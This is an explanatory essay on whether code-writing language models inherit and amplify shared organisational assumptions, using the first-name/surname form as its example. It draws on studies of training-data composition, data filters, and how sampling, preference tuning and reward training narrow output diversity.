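# Do language models that write code inherit and amplify the shared assumptions of organisations?

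## What does it mean for a model to inherit an organisation's assumptions?

A large language model is a program that can write an essay or a working computer program on request by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a vast collection of existing prose and code, much of it from companies, public institutions and professional communities. People in these groups share habits, such as how they lay out a program, what they call its parts and which facts they keep about a customer. Some engineers now argue that models pick up these habits, narrow them further and spread the result to every user.

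"Inherit" and "assume" are figures of speech in that argument, since a model has no employer and no opinion about customers. A researcher can, however, count how often a choice occurs in the text that went into the model and in the text that comes out.

A sign-up form illustrates most of the difficulties. Someone asks a model for a sign-up page for a website. The model produces a form with boxes for "First name" and "Surname" and requires both to be filled in, although the request mentioned neither the boxes nor the requirement.

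### How a model arrives at the form

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software splits the collected text into short pieces, each a word or part of one. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next piece a slightly higher probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody explains surnames to the model during this process, but if a line defining `last_name` usually follows a line defining `first_name` in the training text, the model learns to give `last_name` a high probability in that spot, whether the reason for the pattern was good, bad or forgotten.

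The model writes by repeating the same prediction. It draws a next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Raising it gives unlikely pieces more of a chance, and at a low enough setting the model always picks the most likely piece. The model writes code the same way, since a program is also text.

A model at this point is a base model. If asked for a sign-up form, it may well continue with a second request, as a page of forum questions would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. In preference tuning, people or other models compare its answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes programs, software tests them, and training makes the passing programs more likely. Developers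 increasingly rely on post-training to improve their models, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name. Many models now also work inside a coding agent, software that lets a model read files, run commands and revise its own code.

The two name boxes could have come from several sources, and the finished page would look the same in each case. Public code may be full of them, raters may have liked the form that looked familiar, or a test may have checked that an empty surname produces an error.

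The boxes are a default, the choice a model makes when the request does not specify one. They are also a convention, a choice that many programmers make even though others would also work. Neither term implies a mistake, because any working program involves hundreds of choices that the request left out, and specifying them all would take the user about as much work as writing the program.

### What the form takes for granted

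The form is built on the assumptions that a name splits into two parts, that the given name comes first, and that everybody has both. None of these holds everywhere. The W3C, the consortium that publishes many of the web's standards, says in its guide to personal names that many people in parts of southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only a given name. Most Icelanders have a given name and a description of whose child they are, and their telephone directories list people by given name. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, the part of the HTML standard that deals with forms, encourages web authors to prefer a single broad name field, because narrower ones "tend to expose Western biases".

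Probably nobody can say who first assumed that everyone has a first name and a last name, and paper forms had the two boxes before there were websites. But we can trace how the assumption persisted in Django, a widely used framework, or kit of ready-made parts, for building websites. Its standard user record has a first name and a last name. Around 2007, Wang filed a bug report, *Non-Western person names*, asking which of Yao Ming's names was his "first" one and proposing a single full-name field. One contributor wanted to set the name order by the website's locale, but Wang answered that the order depends on where the person comes from. Another thought that relabelling the existing fields would solve 90% of the trouble without disturbing existing code. About three years later, a maintainer closed the report in favour of a more general project to let each site define its own user record.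 Around that time, Willison (2010), one of Django's creators, wrote that he was "not at all comfortable" with the distinction between first and last names.

Django's current documentation still lists separate fields for first name and last name, and marks both as optional. So the framework supplies the split, and whoever writes the form adds the rule that both fields must be filled in. Several people can contribute to an assumption of this kind, each by doing something fairly reasonable.

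Tests are unlikely to expose the assumption that everyone has a surname. A programmer might check that the form accepts "Jane Smith" and rejects a blank surname. Both tests pass, but the second passes because of the faulty assumption. The stored data won't help much either. The W3C warns that people with one name type "." or "Mr." into the family-name box just to get past it, so the database appears to hold a surname for every customer.

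Reading the code may not reveal the assumption either. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) argues that generated code can express "the same misunderstanding as fluent implementation", so that ordinary review misses it. This argument is theoretical, not a measurement. For names, it also applies to human code, since the two-box form looks professional after decades of use by professional developers.

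### Conway's law

The idea that an organisation shapes what it builds is older than language models. In April 1968 the trade magazine *Datamation* printed Melvin Conway's *How Do Committees Invent?*, after the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected it on the grounds that he had not proved his thesis. On his website, Conway says that when an organisation designs a system, the system's structure will always be "a copy of the organization's communication structure". Fred Brooks called this Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, and the name is still used.

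A system can be drawn as dots joined by lines, with a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that connect. The organisation can be drawn the same way, with a dot for each design group and a line between any two groups that talk. Some group designed each part. If two parts connect, their designers must have agreed on how, so either two groups talked or one group designed both parts. If two parts do not connect, there was nothing to discuss. The drawing of the system therefore maps onto the drawing of the organisation with its connections intact, which mathematicians call a homomorphism. Where each part had its own group, the two drawings are identical.

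Conway put "proof" in quotation marks and allowed in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. His best-known example is an anecdote about a research firm that had eight people to write two compilers (programs that translate a programming language for the machine). The firm put five people on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

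Conway argued that dividing up an organisation's work rules out every design that would need a conversation between people who have no channel for it. He concluded that no design group can therefore be "both organized and unbiased". Every later delegation narrows the range of possible designs further.

According to Softpanorama, which reprints Conway's paper, a Harvard Business School team later found that distributed teams tend to develop more modular products, as Conway's law predicts. Verraes (2022) argues in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* that the law holds for new or flexible systems but not for old, tangled ones, which stay the same however often managers rearrange the teams. Conway told Verraes that he regards the relationship between organisation and design as "a constraint and no more".

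Conway's law applies to the structure of the sign-up form and hardly at all to its content. Suppose a retailer had one team for accounts and another for payments, and each built its own name boxes, so customers typed their names twice. The code becomes public and a model trains on it. A shopkeeper who works alone then asks the model for a web shop and gets two separate name records, which match two teams the shop never had. That would be inheritance in Conway's sense, but it is a conjecture, and recent writing that applies Conway to AI is mostly about other things. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that modular code and the division of labour were responses to the limits of human working memory, and that people who impose them on models impose those limits too. *Arbiter* (2026) applies the law to system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, and finds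 contradictions in one coding agent's prompt that read like the work of separate teams. However, it infers the teams from the text, and one forgetful author could have produced the same contradictions.

Taken strictly, Conway's law is a reason to doubt that models inherit an organisation's assumptions. If a design copies whatever built it, code written by a model should resemble the model, and the influence of the organisations behind the training text should fade. *What outlasts the code* (Garner, 2026), a consultancy's essay, asserts both that agents inherit the assumptions in existing frameworks and spread them in minutes, and that the code they write takes on the agents' own tangled shape. Both claims may be true, but they give different causes for the form the code takes.

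### Why organisations resemble one another

Conway's law cannot explain why thousands of unconnected firms have the same surname box, because the box does not copy any firm's organisation chart. A sociology paper, DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, offers a better explanation. It starts from the paradox that, once a field of organisations has formed, "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". DiMaggio and Powell call this process isomorphism, meaning sameness of form, and describe three pressures behind it.

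Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads an organisation that is unsure what to do to copy one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from job to job. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case in which these pressures overlapped. The New York public television station WNET lost government money under the Reagan administration and had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

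The same pressures could plausibly have produced the form. A payment company may require a surname. A new firm, unsure what to ask its customers, may copy a bigger site or use whatever fields its software supplies. WordPress, another widely used website system, also has first name and last name fields in its user profiles (greatislander's ticket, *User profile first name, last name, nickname and email fields*). Programmers also learn to use these two fields from one another. Dürst recalled on a W3C mailing list that even some standards working groups had put "first name" and "last name" into their specifications.

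None of these pressures selects a practice because it works best. Organisations do also copy practices that work, so a practice being common is some evidence that it works well, but weaker evidence than it looks. A model that learns from how often a practice appears has no separate way to judge how well it works.

### The chain from organisation to user

Put together, the claim has four links:

1. Organisations wrote much of the training text.
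2. That text carries assumptions which its authors shared, such as the two-part name.
3. A model reproduces the commonest of those assumptions, and does so more often than its sources do.
4. Many people use the same few models, so many people receive the same result.

The third link contains two claims, that models inherit assumptions and that they amplify them, and the second is much stronger. Suppose, using invented figures, that of every hundred sign-up forms in the training text, 70 require a first name and a surname, 20 have a single name field, and 10 make the surname optional. A model that only inherits this pattern will write about 70 forms that require both names over a hundred requests. A model that amplifies it will write more, say 95. If *p* is the share of the most common choice in the sources and *q* is its share in the output, inheriting means that *q* is roughly equal to *p*,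 and amplifying means that *q* is greater than *p*.

The difference is large for a person with one name. Under inheritance, 30 in a hundred new forms will accept them, as before, but under amplification only five will. Inheritance keeps an old convention going, which may be bad enough, but only amplification reduces variety.

*p* is hard to measure because a popular framework's files may appear thousands of times in the training text, and it is not obvious whether to count them once or every time. It might be fairer to compare the model's output with the forms that human programmers write when given the same request. *q* also depends on the sampling temperature. At a low enough temperature, a model whose probabilities exactly match its sources will still write the most common form nearly every time.

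The fourth link can hold without the third. Garner describes OpenClaw, a template for AI agents that became very popular within weeks and that trusted its users by default. Developers who copied the template also copied this default, and over 30,000 installations ran with authentication disabled. The assumption could spread this way without any model learning it, so the speed at which an assumption spreads is poor evidence about what training does.

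People who make the overall claim also tend to treat three separate findings as one: that models' outputs are alike, that they fail alike, and that organisations' text is the cause. A researcher could establish the first by comparing a hundred forms, but would have to try signing up on each with a single name to establish the second. To find evidence for the third, the researcher would have to study the training text itself, ideally by changing it and seeing whether the forms change.

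### Other explanations for the same result

Suppose five models from five companies each write a form with separate boxes for first and last name, and all five forms reject a customer who has only one name. The training text could be the cause, but there are also more ordinary explanations.

Perhaps the five pages are alike because the task has one best answer. All five presumably hide the password as the user types it, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of organisations. This explanation looks weak for names, given what WHATWG recommends, but it has some support, since the W3C accepts that some sites need the parts of a name separately, to sort a list or to address a customer properly.

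The request may also have been ambiguous. "A sign-up page for my website" leaves out who will sign up, and five human programmers might have filled the gap in the same way. A researcher can check this by adding that some customers have only one name and asking again. If the models drop the surname rule, they were filling a gap. If they keep it, they are following the convention despite an instruction, which would be much more worrying.

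The remaining possibility is that handling names correctly is hard for everyone. Software needs an extra field for the pronunciation of a Japanese name before it can sort the name, because the characters don't determine how it is pronounced. In the Django discussion that Wang began, one contributor sketched a scheme that gave every part of a name its own record, with a position, a sorting position and a role, but doubted that it was worth the complexity. Programmers who have never met and who learned from different books will still fail on many of the same names, because few people get those right. Anyone who counts the failures that models share therefore has to know how many to expect from difficulty alone. Estimating that requires taking programs that people wrote for the same task and running them on the same names.

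## How much of the training text comes from organisations?

The first step in the argument is that organisations wrote much of the training text. This looks like the easiest step to check because it only requires counting, but anyone who counts has to infer who wrote each page, since web pages rarely record it. Most of the training text comes from the web. Researchers outside the big AI companies usually get it from Common Crawl, a foundation that has collected public web pages for 18 years and gives them away.

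### Websites with an "about" page

Many websites describe their owners on a page called something like "About us". For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues searched Common Crawl's collections from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million English-language websites with such a page. They counted a site as an organisation's if the page's address contained "about-us", and as an individual's if it contained "about-me" or "bio". Many addresses just said "about", so they trained a classifier, a small program that sorts items into categories, to label those sites. It used the share of words like "I", "we" and "she" on the page, and the number of people the page named.

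The final dataset had about 7.7 million organisations and 2.6 million individuals, a ratio of about three to one. On pages with known labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.892. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier was least certain about businesses whose "about" page is mostly the founder's life story.

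The three-to-one ratio compares numbers of websites, so a plumber's five-page site counts as much as a blog with ten years of posts. Lucy and colleagues took one random page from each site, and the organisations' pages tended to be shorter. Firms probably have more reason than hobbyists to publish an "about" page, and people who write only on other people's sites, in forums and comments, don't appear at all. Three quarters is therefore likely to be too high an estimate of organisations' share of the words.

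### Words instead of websites

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a large language model label a sample of web pages by topic and format, trained small classifiers to imitate its labels, and ran them over 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned Common Crawl text. No topic dominates. Entertainment makes up 8.1% of the text, politics 7.9%, finance and business 7.5%, and software development a little over 2%. Formats are more uneven, with personal blogs at 22.9%, product pages at 11.5%, news articles at 9.0% and comment sections at 8.3%.

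A page's format can suggest whether an organisation or an individual wrote it, but doesn't prove it. Product pages, organisations' own news, their "about" pages, customer support and legal notices make up 18% of the text, and news organisations' articles make up another 9%. Blogs, comments, user reviews, question-and-answer forums and personal "about" pages, which suggest individual writers, make up 35%. The other 38% includes tutorials, essays, lists and academic papers, which could come from either organisations or individuals. On these figures, organisations wrote between 27% and 65% of the text, which is much of it but not necessarily most. The format labels are also imperfect. The format classifier matched the large model on about 92% of the pages where that model was confident, and the large model was unsure about roughly a fifth of pages.

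Lists of the biggest sources can give a different impression because many of those sources are institutions, but they make up a small part of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 pages. C4's largest single source was Google's patent site, and a second patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, scientific publishers and US government sites also supplied a lot of text. In the text that Wettig and colleagues studied, about 18,500 websites had more than a thousand pages each, and 14.7 million had fewer.

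The current list is more mixed. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives some of the most frequent sites in Common Crawl as of December 2025, including Wikipedia, eBay, europa.eu (the European Union's site) and blogspot.com, which hosts people's blogs.

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) released more detailed labels for over three billion documents from collections now in use. The labels cover 18 properties, including how far commercial interests influence a document and which of 37 business sectors it concerns, but none records whether a person or an organisation wrote it.

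### What the filters remove

Developers discard most of the pages a crawl collects. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) started with 248.4 billion pages and kept 23.6 billion. Deleting exact copies removed 63% of the pages, and filtering out near-copies, other languages and text that looked poor removed most of the rest. By deleting copies, developers partly decide whether copies count towards *p*, the share of the most common choice in the sources.

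Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters from earlier models, six for quality and four for recognising English, and found that the quality filters favoured individuals' pages. They had expected these filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors. One of the ten, a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages that are very short, repeat themselves a lot, or lack common words like "the" and "of". It removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, which lowers the organisations' share from 75% to about 74%.

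Subject made a much bigger difference. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites, about 20% from legal, financial and technology sites, and 19% from personal blogs. The rules remove pages that are mostly product names and pictures, and they keep ordinary paragraphs regardless of whether a professional wrote them.

Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good. Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict version of each filter that kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages.

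| What the filter compares pages with | Organisations' share of the pages kept |
|---|---|
| No filter | 75.0% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 63.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia, by a classifier | 69.7% |
| Wikipedia, by how predictable the words are | 69.7% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | 72.4% |
| English text in general (fastText) | 58.3% |

The row below "No filter" reproduces the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Every filter in the table lowers the organisations' share. But when the filters removed only the worst tenth, that share stayed within one percentage point of 75%, so the effect depends on how strictly the developer filters. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in sequence.

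The choice of comparison text affects how many software pages a filter keeps. The Reddit filter kept 20% of pages from software and data sites, twice the overall rate, and 34% of pages from people who called themselves software engineers. It also ranked blogs in both the top tenth and the bottom tenth unusually often.

Two newer filters change the mixture more. FineWeb-Edu is a small model that predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page. DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection, which is mostly conversations with GPT-4. The next table sorts Wettig and colleagues' figures for these filters by probable author, using the same format groups as above.

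| Probable author | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| News organisations | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Individuals | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| Could be either | 38% | 62% | 49% |

Most of the fall in the first row comes from product pages, which drop from 11.5% of the text to 4.1% under FineWeb-Edu and 2.8% under DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu replaces them largely with encyclopaedia-style articles, which rise from 3.6% to 15.2%, and academic writing, which rises from 2.7% to 9.7%. This shift from advertising to scholarly and reference writing weakens the claim that models learn from corporate text, but it fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea of normative pressure fairly well, since members of a profession learn to write alike wherever they work.

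Lucy and colleagues found that the filters for English can mistake English text for another language when it contains the names of people, products or places from outside the English-speaking world. One filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. All four filters scored pages from Asia lowest, even after allowing for topic. A filter like this could plausibly remove some of the pages from which a model would learn that many people have only one name. The training text would then contain fewer alternatives to the two-box name form, for reasons unrelated to any organisation's structure.

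### Who writes public code

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, calls The Stack v2 the industry standard among open collections of code. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built it from an archive of GitHub, the largest site for publishing code (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They took the latest version of each project and removed duplicates and files generated by programs. They trained their largest model on about 528 million files from this collection.

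It is hard to say how many of those files come from companies, hobbyists or students. GitHub distinguishes personal accounts from organisation accounts, but an engineer can publish work code under her own name, and a student club can open an organisation account.

Licences give weak evidence of how much code comes from organisations. A company that wants others to use its code normally attaches a licence, because nobody could lawfully reuse the code without one. Lozhkov and colleagues had no project-wide licence on record for 96.93% of the projects, and had to search the files of those projects for one. This may mean that most public projects are exercises, experiments and personal sites. But a project with no licence on record may still have one, and small projects make up a smaller share of the code than of the projects. Lozhkov and colleagues also affected the mixture by keeping unlicensed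 files and files with permissive licences, and leaving out code under commercial licences and under "copyleft" ones, which oblige people who adapt the code to share it on the same terms.

Even an exact count of authors would miss part of what organisations contribute. A student who builds a website with Django writes the project, but the framework supplies the split between first and last names. Deleting duplicates from the training text removes extra copies of Django but leaves the thousands of different projects that refer to its `last_name` field.

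The Stack v2 also includes pull requests, which are proposals to change a project, and reviewers' comments on them. Reviewers often use these comments to explain to newcomers how a project does things. Training on this text exposes a model to a community's habits and some of the arguments for them.

### What organisations keep private

Companies keep most of their internal code private, so a model learns more from the code they publish. That code is probably not typical of what they write. A firm has usually cleaned up a library before releasing it, and it has little reason to release an old billing system that several departments have patched over the years.

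The same goes for prose. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login. A crawler can collect a shop's public sign-up page but not the customer database, where people have typed "." as their surname. The model is therefore trained on the form without the evidence that the form fails.

Huntley (2025), in *llm weights vs the papercuts of corporate*, describes how this gap appears inside a company. A coding agent can easily package a standard database in a container (a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run). In a large company that restricts internet access and sends downloads through its own servers, the same task fails repeatedly until someone writes out the company's rules for the agent. Huntley thinks new companies that accept the model's choices, down to function names, will do better than old ones that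 resist them, and he advises the old ones to give up their "dogma".

The essay is opinion and has no figures, but the container example counts against the claim that models inherit the assumptions of organisations in general. The agent follows the conventions of public code but not those of the company it works for. A broader training set might not help much, since every company's network is different and the request left out the details. Huntley's advice matters for the later steps of the argument because, if companies drop their own conventions to make the model work better, they will come to resemble one another whatever was in the training text.

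### What outsiders cannot count

All these figures come from open collections, and the leading laboratories don't say how closely their own data match them. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers usually share the size of the training text, its cut-off date and perhaps the main sources, but keep the detailed composition private. Companies that let anyone download a finished model often keep the data private too, and Essential AI sees the field becoming less open as the collections grow. Among the exceptions, *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on a more open model, lists English web text as the largest part of the model's training data. That agrees with the open collections, but one documented model is weak evidence about undocumented ones. A laboratory that had bought a lot of private company code could have a very different mixture without outsiders knowing.

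Text written by machines makes the count harder still. Older collections already contained some. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google's site translates such patents by machine. Dodge and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit on the share translated by machine, because some applicants supply their own translations. Developers now also produce such text on purpose. Essential AI describes a mathematics collection whose makers had a language model rewrite the best web pages before training on them. If a company's engineer wrote the original page and a model rewrote every sentence, it is unclear how to classify the result in a count by author.

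## Why do models favour the most common answer?

A model that repeated the habits in its training text at the rates at which they occur would inherit them without amplifying them. If a model's output is less varied than its training text, something must be making common choices more frequent and rare ones rarer. In principle, pretraining does not do this, although it is the obvious explanation.

### Pretraining rewards matching frequencies

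In Python, a programmer can put a customer's name into a greeting by writing an f-string, which marks a gap for the name inside the text, by joining the pieces with a plus sign, or by calling a function named `format`. All three produce the same greeting. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers in the training text used f-strings 60% of the time, plus signs 30% and `format` 10%.

During pretraining, the model's penalty on each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the programmer wrote. If it gives the three methods their actual shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. A model that gave them 90%, 8% and 2% would have a slightly lower penalty on every f-string but a much higher one on everything else, for an average of 1.21. A model that gave f-strings 100% would have an infinite penalty the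 first time a programmer used a plus sign instead.

Probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, which match the true frequencies, give the lowest penalty. The extra penalty for any other set is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true frequencies. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only when they match. So for an ideal predictor, the most common choice's share of the output, *q*, equals its share of the sources, *p*.

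These frequencies depend on context, however. If f-strings are more common in tutorials than in old business software, a request that reads like a tutorial will get more of them. Chat assistants also wrap every request in the same template of markers, which makes their contexts somewhat similar. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these templates make a model's answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperature.

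### Sampling settings

At the lowest temperature the model writes an f-string every time, although its probabilities are still 60%, 30% and 10%. Slightly higher temperatures narrow the output less. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The software applies temperature to each piece of text separately, so this calculation is exact only when a single piece determines the method. That is nearly true for f-strings, because the letter "f" before the quotation mark identifies the method.

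### The mathematics of preference tuning

Users can change the temperature, but post-training changes the probabilities themselves. In preference tuning, developers want answers that score well with raters, but they also want the model to stay fairly close to the base model, because a model that chases the score too hard starts to produce nonsense. A common way to balance the two is to maximise

average reward − *β* × (divergence from the base model)

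where *β* sets the price of moving away. Write π₀(*y*) for the base model's probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) for the tuned model's, and *r*(*y*) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is then the sum, over all answers, of

π(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − *β* ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))]

Since *r* equals *β* ln(exp(*r*/*β*)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−*β* × π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*) / [π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)])

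Apart from a constant, the sum of these terms is −*β* times the divergence between π and a set of probabilities proportional to π₀ exp(*r*/*β*). A divergence is never negative and is zero only for a perfect match, so the best possible tuned model is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If raters like all three greetings equally, the last factor is the same for each, and the tuned model still writes them at 60, 30 and 10. Preference tuning therefore has no built-in tendency to favour the common answer, at least at its optimum.

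That changes if raters like an answer partly because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, since people tend to prefer text that is easy to process and resembles what they have seen before. They call this typicality bias. Their model of the reward is the answer's true merit plus *α* times ln π₀(*y*), which uses the base model's probability as a stand-in for familiarity. Putting this into the formula adds a factor exp(*α* ln π₀/*β*), which is just π₀ to the power *α*/*β*, so

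π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(merit/*β*)

If *α* is twice *β*, the power is 3. Cubing shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and rescaling them gives about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. Lowering the temperature to a third would have the same effect, but here the change is built into the model. If a user then samples at a temperature of 0.5, which is a power of 2, the combined power is 6.

| How the model writes the greeting | F-string | Plus sign | `format` |
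|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the training text | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Preference tuning, power of 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Both together | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A rare method can still become the most common answer if it is good enough, but typicality bias means it has to be better by a wider margin. Without the bias, `format` would need a merit advantage of about 1.8*β* to become as common as the f-string. With the bias at a power of 3, it needs three times that.

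### Do raters really prefer the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimates of *α* were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07, and a one-standard-deviation rise in typicality multiplied the odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of *α* fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

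They also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference collections. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because most of those collections have no separate correctness ratings to adjust for, and in one the rater was GPT-4.

The bias looks real to me only in the sense that matters for the formula.

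Raters favour familiar answers, which narrows the model's output whatever the reason for the preference. They may be rewarding clarity or completeness rather than familiarity itself, since equally correct answers can differ in both and common phrasing is often clearer. This seems quite likely for code, because a colleague who has to maintain a program benefits from recognising its style.

The estimates of *α* can't go straight into the formula, because they relate to the average per piece of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Developers also choose different values of *β*. For both reasons, the power of 3 is only an illustration. Collecting more ratings would not remove the effect, because even a perfectly estimated reward can carry the raters' preference for conventional answers, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points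 out.

### Models narrow before anyone rates them

Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because much of the narrowing happens before preference tuning starts. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models, Tulu 3, after each stage of training. The base model scored 45%. Training on examples of good answers cut this to 21%, and preference tuning cut it further to 11%.

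In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar result with a test much like the greeting example. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to pick one of three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and it picked the first option 98% of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because some gaps between the first and second option were so wide that restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature near 17, and the service allows at most 2.

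The request stated the odds, so this test measures whether models can randomise on demand, and only indirectly whether they reproduce the training text. The comparison with base models is more informative. Jang and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change for the output to match the target. This share was about 0.2 for three base models and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for their tuned versions. The tuned Mistral model scored 0.45, and its developers say they post-trained it only on examples, so raters' preferences cannot explain its result. Further pretraining did not worsen the match, as the base model Qwen2.5 scored 0.20 and a version trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, scored 0.17.

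The tuned model still had the information. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down the probabilities in a single answer, the error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. Zhang and colleagues base a prompting remedy on the same difference.

### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed account of the training stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of fairly small models (7 billion internal numbers each) whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. They compared 13 of these copies on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and code, generating 16 answers to each request.

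The study used four measures of variety. One counts distinct word sequences, and another estimates how far the answers contradict one another. The main measure turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distances between the lists. The fourth, the Vendi score, uses the same lists to estimate how many different answers a set effectively contains.

Two of the model lines, Think and Instruct, went through all three stages of post-training. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

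| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Automatic rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

On average the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so 16 answers effectively contained fewer than two distinct ones. The wording often became more varied, however. Think's stories used a much wider range of word sequences than the base model's, but their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model used to judge quality chose Think's stories over the base model's 97% of the time.

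Sampling settings explain little of this. Moving the base model from its recommended settings to those in the study, which use a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, reduced its variety of meaning by 11%. Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without its reasoning, and concluded that this restores no variety. That is right for mathematics and code, but in their figures the variety of summaries roughly doubled, while quality fell sharply.

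Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early collapse to its examples, about 2.3 million of them, which came from just two other models. Instruct's examples came from a broader set of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, because Instruct's training on examples started from the already narrowed Think model and restored some of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports the general point, finding that training on examples can increase or reduce a model's variety, depending on the model and the data.

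If the two teacher models are the cause, this stage amplifies their habits directly and any organisation's habits only through them. The teachers may well have passed on conventions from public code, but these measurements do not separate those conventions from the teachers' own quirks.

### Rewarding only programs that pass

With automatic rewards, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. By the formula above, training should not change the relative proportions of the methods that work, because every passing program gets the same reward. But the formula describes the end point of ideal training with a penalty for diverging from the base model, and actual training works by trial and error.

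Suppose half of a model's programs fail, and the working half splits 60/30/10 between the f-string, plus-sign and `format` greetings. These working programs then make up 30%, 15% and 5% of all attempts. In the simplest form of this training, each update raises an answer's score (the logarithm of its probability, before rescaling) in proportion to both how often the model gives that answer and how far its reward exceeds the average. The f-string's score rises twice as fast as the plus sign's, although both earn the same reward. By the time only 1% of programs fail, the split among working programs has become roughly 88/10/2.

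Rare methods can also miss out on rewards by chance. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem, a method with a 5% share is missing from about two batches in three, and it can't be rewarded when it doesn't appear. Developers can use the divergence penalty to pull the model back towards its earlier mixture of methods, but Olmo 3's developers left it out at this stage. According to *PRISM* (2026), the narrowing can also stall improvement, because the rewards go to variants of one solution once a model's attempts have become alike.

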